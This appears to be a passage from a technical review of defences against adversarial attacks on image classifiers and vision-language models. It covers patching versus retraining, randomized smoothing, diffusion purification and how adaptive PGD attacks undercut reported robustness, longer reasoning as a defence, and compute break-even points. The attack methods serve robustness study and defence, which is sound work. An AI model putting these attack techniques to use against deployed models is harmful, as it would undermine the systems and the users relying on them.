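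The reported accuracies are doubtful evidence of robustness. An undefended vision transformer should score close to zero under AutoAttack at 8/255, yet this one scored 73.7%, so the attack images were probably weak. With the AutoAttack patch, the second transformer scored 99.2% under PGD and 99.0% on clean images, although a proper attack can never raise accuracy. The training method also attacks the model without the new patch, and the paper reports no fresh attack on the patched model. The comparison between merging and sequential training is still useful. Anyone deploying such a patch should rerun the attack with the patch active.

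### How many attacked images an update needs

More examples of an attack help less and less. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, measured this for an image classifier from the YOLOv8 family, which is better known for object detection. They retrained it on different numbers of correctly labelled PGD images, together with clean copies:

| Attacked training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images |
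|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.0% | 0.0% |
| 442 | 80.4% | 32.6% |
| 897 | 80.4% | 57.4% |
| 1,794 | 80.1% | 66.8% |
| 4,498 | 79.3% | 69.7% |
| 10,790 | 77.7% | 71.0% |

The first 1,794 images raise accuracy under attack by 66.8 points and lower clean accuracy by 2.9. The next 8,996 raise accuracy under attack by another 4.2 points and lower clean accuracy by another 2.4. If the goal is overall accuracy, the first group is worthwhile when attackers alter more than about 4% of inputs, and the second only when they alter more than about 36%.

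All the test images came from PGD-10 attacks on the original network at a bound of 4/255. A new attack on the retrained network would probably find more failures, so these accuracies overstate its robustness. Accuracy may also have flattened because the network has already learned most of what it can from these perturbations. If so, training on new attacks against the updated weights would help more than adding images of the same kind.

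### Patch or retrain

The choice depends on whether the retraining budget limits hours or the number of updates. Two owners could therefore respond differently to the same new attack, even if both their models take as long to train as Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

An online service that can replace its model at any time and wants to defend against a new attack quickly should try replay fine-tuning first. Fine-tuning takes about 3.4 hours, and if the result is too weak, the service can still retrain from scratch in 61 hours. Trying fine-tuning first lowers the expected total time if it has more than about a 6% chance of being good enough, or more than 25% if the alternative is the 13-hour retraining with random attacks. The fine-tuned model also gives users some protection while a longer run finishes.

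The hospital supplier described at the start has one update slot, four months away, and a few hundred examples of the attack. Retraining and patching each fit easily into four months, so the supplier can train both candidates and submit whichever tests better. On the CIFAR-10 figures, retraining gives 2.5 points more union accuracy than the patch but 3.3 points less clean accuracy. Since the update must not reduce the approved accuracy, the patch could be the better submission even though it is less robust.

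The update trained with the penalty could also fail. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the first replay update lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points without the penalty and by 3.4 with it. If neither candidate meets the approved level, the supplier has to keep the existing weights and look for protection outside the model.

Before training, the supplier should try to reproduce the attack from its examples. With working code, it can generate new attacks against every version of the model, rather than only testing whether the model handles the saved images. If it can't reproduce the attack, it must keep some examples out of training for the test. If it holds back 100, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The remaining few hundred are on the steep part of Salman and Bicakci's curve, where each additional example is worth collecting.

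With a single slot, the choices made before release matter most, because the deployed model has only the robustness from its initial training during the supplier's grace period of at least four months. In the CIFAR-10 test, 8.5 more hours of initial training raised union accuracy over all four attacks from 1.2% to 31.3%. It also lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points, a drop the supplier could have included in the original approval.

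## What can be done when the model cannot be retrained

If the owner cannot change the weights, any added protection has to come from extra computation when the model runs. The owner can clean each input before it reaches the model, combine the model's outputs on several altered copies of the input, or let a model that reasons in text reason for longer. These methods avoid retraining the model, but each prediction takes more compute.

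### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big)$$

The noise η is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this vote comes with a guarantee. If a noisy copy gets the winning class with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 length below *R* can alter the result:

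$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes the arrangement that makes the attack easiest, in which all the noisy copies with a different answer lie beyond a flat boundary. An attacker who moves the image also moves all its noisy copies. If 90% of the copies are on the near side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the image, or 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32 when σ = 0.25. Moving the image that far puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied.

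A radius of 0.32 covers changing one value in a CIFAR-10 image by about a third of its range, or changing every value by about 1.5/255. The usual ℓ∞ attack, at 8/255, can move the image by up to 1.74 in ℓ2 distance, so this certificate does not cover it. The certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

### Putting a denoiser in front

An ordinary classifier makes many mistakes on noisy images, so smoothing it directly gives very small certified radii. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) solves this by placing a denoiser before the classifier. The certificate then applies to the two networks together, and the classifier's weights don't change. The denoiser must be trained, however, and *DE-CROP* (2022) trains it with limited data, for classifiers that the owner can reach only through an API.

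Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed that training too by using a public diffusion model as the denoiser:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image.
2. Find the diffusion step whose noise level matches, and scale the noisy image to suit it.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with an unmodified classifier.
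5. Repeat with fresh noise and take the vote.

Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0-to-1 scale. Noise of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale therefore becomes 0.5, and halving a radius measured on the wider scale converts it back.

On ImageNet, the classifier's accuracy without noise or denoising was 88.6%. These are the results with the defence, where certified accuracy is the share of images with both a correct answer and a large enough radius:

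| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at ℓ2 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the image. Even the largest radius here is small for ImageNet, where an ℓ∞ change of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of about 6. On CIFAR-10, an off-the-shelf vision transformer reached 88.1% clean accuracy and 63.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the usual bound.

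Running the diffusion model for its full series of random steps took longer and gave worse results. Each step adds new noise, and the model fills in details that were not in the original image. A more advanced sampler that adds no noise at each step improved accuracy, but it needed 35 passes through the diffusion model instead of one. For the CIFAR-10 transformer at σ = 0.25, clean accuracy rose only from 84.9% to 86.1%.

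### How many passes a prediction needs

A prediction needs far fewer noisy copies than a certificate. If the classifier assigns 90% of noisy copies to the same class, a random sample of ten will include at least six from that class 99.8% of the time, so ten copies are usually enough. That takes ten passes through the denoiser and ten through the classifier.

The certificate needs a reliable lower limit on *p*. If 90 of 100 copies agree, the true probability could be as low as 0.77 at 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius from 0.32 to 0.19. If 9,000 of 10,000 agree, the radius is 0.31. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image on ImageNet and 100,000 on CIFAR-10. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius at σ = 0.25 is at most about 0.95, which explains zeros like those at 1.0 in the table.

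On an A100, their CIFAR-10 system processed 825 copies per second, so a ten-copy prediction takes about 12 milliseconds and a certificate takes two minutes. Certifying the full test set would take two weeks. For ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32, which would mean four hours per certificate. For networks of this size, it seems more likely that the figure is for the whole batch, in which case a certificate takes about eight minutes.

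An owner can use ten copies for everyday predictions and certify only a sample of those predictions. The sample shows how often the defence holds, but predictions outside it remain uncertified.

### Purification and its falling scores

Like denoised smoothing, diffusion-based purification adds noise to the input and then removes it, but it usually runs many denoising steps and classifies the result once. The noise is meant to mask the adversarial perturbation, and the denoising steps are meant to restore a natural image. Purification provides no certificate of robustness because it doesn't take a vote over many noisy copies, so the evidence for its robustness comes from testing it against attacks.

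Nie and colleagues (2022) initially reported that DiffPure, the best-known version, had robust accuracies of 70.64% and 71.29% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with two sizes of WideResNet. Their attack had to send gradients back through a long random process, and it approximated those gradients to save memory. Lee and Kim (*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, 2023) questioned whether attacks designed for adversarially trained networks were suitable for testing purification, and their recommended procedure lowered the second figure to 51.13%. *DiffAttack* (2023) lowered the two original figures to 46.88% and 45.31%.

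*ADBM* (2024) used a simpler attack and found 45.83%. It ran PGD with exact gradients, recomputing activations to save memory, and averaged the gradient over many random runs of the purifier because a perturbation that defeats one run may fail on the next. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several studies have found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers for similar reasons.

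DiffPure has a robust accuracy of about 46%, lower than the 50.5% that Pan and Yao's PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored under AutoAttack. The ResNet-18 also needs only one pass per prediction. But DiffPure's clean accuracy is about 92%, roughly ten points higher than the ResNet-18's.

Some of the remaining robustness seems to depend on randomness that the attacker cannot predict. *PurSAMERE* (2026) lists accuracies of 16.8% and 5.0% for two diffusion purifiers under deterministic attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) estimated a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a purifier with nine diffusion steps, using an attack that occupied two A100s for two days. The compute required keeps the tests small. *NADD* (2026) used 512 images for this reason, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points at an accuracy near 46%.

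Adaptive attacks also defeat simpler ways of cleaning an input. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents on 60 pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. On a subset of 20 pages, accuracy with two diffusion purifiers fell from 45% to 30% and from 25% to 10%. The uncertainty intervals are too wide to rank the two purifiers, but neither result suggests strong protection.

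Results for models that combine images and text often assume the weaker attacker, who does not know about the defence. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that random image transformations raised non-robust models from near zero to about the level of robust ones. Their attacker had the weights and gradients but did not know about the transformations. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes the same assumption as common in tests of CLIP defences. As with the frozen-backbone adapters, much of the benefit may disappear once attackers learn about the defence.

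### Letting the model reason for longer

Letting a reasoning model reason for longer can make it more robust without any change to the input. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason and found that many attacks succeeded less often, in some cases almost never. They did no adversarial training for these tasks. Attacked images were harder, and even with the most reasoning they tried, the vision version of o1 failed on 39% of one set, compared with 46% originally.

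McDonald, Lei and colleagues argue in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (October 2025) that extra compute helps more when the training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. In their explanation, a model can use reasoning to resist an attack only if it can still interpret the image and follow instructions about it. Adversarial training makes attacked images more familiar to the model, and a smaller perturbation bound keeps them closer to ordinary images.

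The main test used three versions of LLaVA. One had no adversarial training, one had an image encoder fine-tuned with FARE at 2/255, and the third, Delta2, had adversarial training at 8/255 throughout pretraining and instruction tuning. A PGD attack targeted a chosen wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. The defence added a correct description of the object and an instruction to trust the text over the image. The description was repeated up to five times to use more compute.

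The table gives the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, over 12 tests:

| Model | 16/255: no defence | One sentence | Five copies | 64/255: no defence | One sentence | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

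The FARE model fits the hypothesis, since five copies added only 2.5 steps at 64/255 but 8.4 at 16/255. Each average at 16/255 has a standard error of about seven steps, although the comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests because it reuses the same tests.

McDonald and colleagues say that even models without adversarial training gained at 16/255, but the table shows a gain of 1.3 steps at that bound, compared with 1.2 at 64/255. The smaller bound made almost no difference to the undefended model, so an attacker still needed only about seven steps.

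The experiment also mixes extra compute with extra information. Most of the gain comes from the first sentence, which contains the correct answer, and repeating it adds less. Real users who ask about an image rarely know the answer already. The measure is also limited, because an attack that needs 27 steps instead of 19 still succeeds.

A second test avoids these problems by having the models reason step by step about 200 attacked images. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% with FARE and from 62.0% to 73.0% with Delta2. Only the last two gains met the study's significance threshold, but the largest gain exceeds the smallest by just nine images. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 points, so size alone did not increase the gain.

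### Evidence from related work

No published study seems to have repeated or directly answered these experiments. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) provides an indirect test using models that control robots, one of which refines its internal state in a loop before acting. Under a PGD-10 attack at 8/255, that model's success rate was 0% whether the loop ran 4, 8 or 12 times, and the attack disturbed its actions by almost the same amount each time.

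This agrees with the prediction that extra compute does little for a fragile model. The study did not test the other half of the hypothesis, because it did not compare the same model before and after adversarial training. Trinh and colleagues also switched off text reasoning in another model and found no clear change, but under random noise, not an attack.

Malik and colleagues found a similar dependence during training. Adversarial training lowered both the clean and robust performance of a standard multimodal model, but helped when the image encoder was already robust. This supports the idea that later defences need robust visual features, though the experiments did not involve extra compute at prediction time.

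Longer reasoning can make a model easier to attack. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models can benefit from longer reasoning, but found that robustness fell steadily as reasoning grew longer when the intermediate steps were exposed. An owner who relies on longer reasoning as a defence should keep those steps hidden.

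### When training becomes cheaper

A defence that runs at every prediction eventually uses more compute than a single training run. The break-even number of predictions is

$$n^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{defended}} - c_{\text{plain}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{train}}$ is the one-time training cost, and the other two terms are the costs of a prediction with and without the defence.

For example, Wang, Ding and Wang's full adversarial fine-tuning of a ViT-B took 4.9 hours, or 17,640 seconds, on an RTX 4090. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system uses a classifier of about the same size. If the two graphics cards are equally fast, which is only roughly true, the break-even points are:

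| Defence at prediction time | Extra time per prediction | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing, 10 copies | about 12 milliseconds | 1.5 million predictions |
| Purification with 100 denoising steps | up to 0.12 seconds | 150,000 predictions |
| Denoised smoothing with a certificate | about 2 minutes | 150 predictions |

The purification row assumes a diffusion model of the same size. A web service that handles 100 images per second would reach the first break-even point in about four hours. A hospital that classifies 500 images a day would take about eight years. Larger images slow down both training and prediction, so they change the ratio of training time to prediction time less than they change either time.

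A test-time defence needs fewer predictions to use as much compute as lightweight fine-tuning. McDonald and colleagues applied FARE to a larger model's image encoder for 9,000 updates of 24 images, with two attack steps per image. That takes about 11 encoder passes per image, or 2.4 million in total. A defence that adds ten encoder passes to every prediction would reach that total after about 240,000 predictions.

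These figures compare compute and do not measure protection. The fine-tuned ViT-B had 41.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, where the smoothed classifier has no useful certificate. Smoothing therefore offers little to an owner worried about attacks of that size, even if the model makes few predictions.

For the hospital supplier that cannot change its model's weights until the next review, the terms of the approval matter more than the break-even point. A denoiser does not change the classifier's weights, but it changes the images the classifier receives and lowers clean accuracy, by almost ten points in the CIFAR-10 example. The regulator may well count that as a change to the product.
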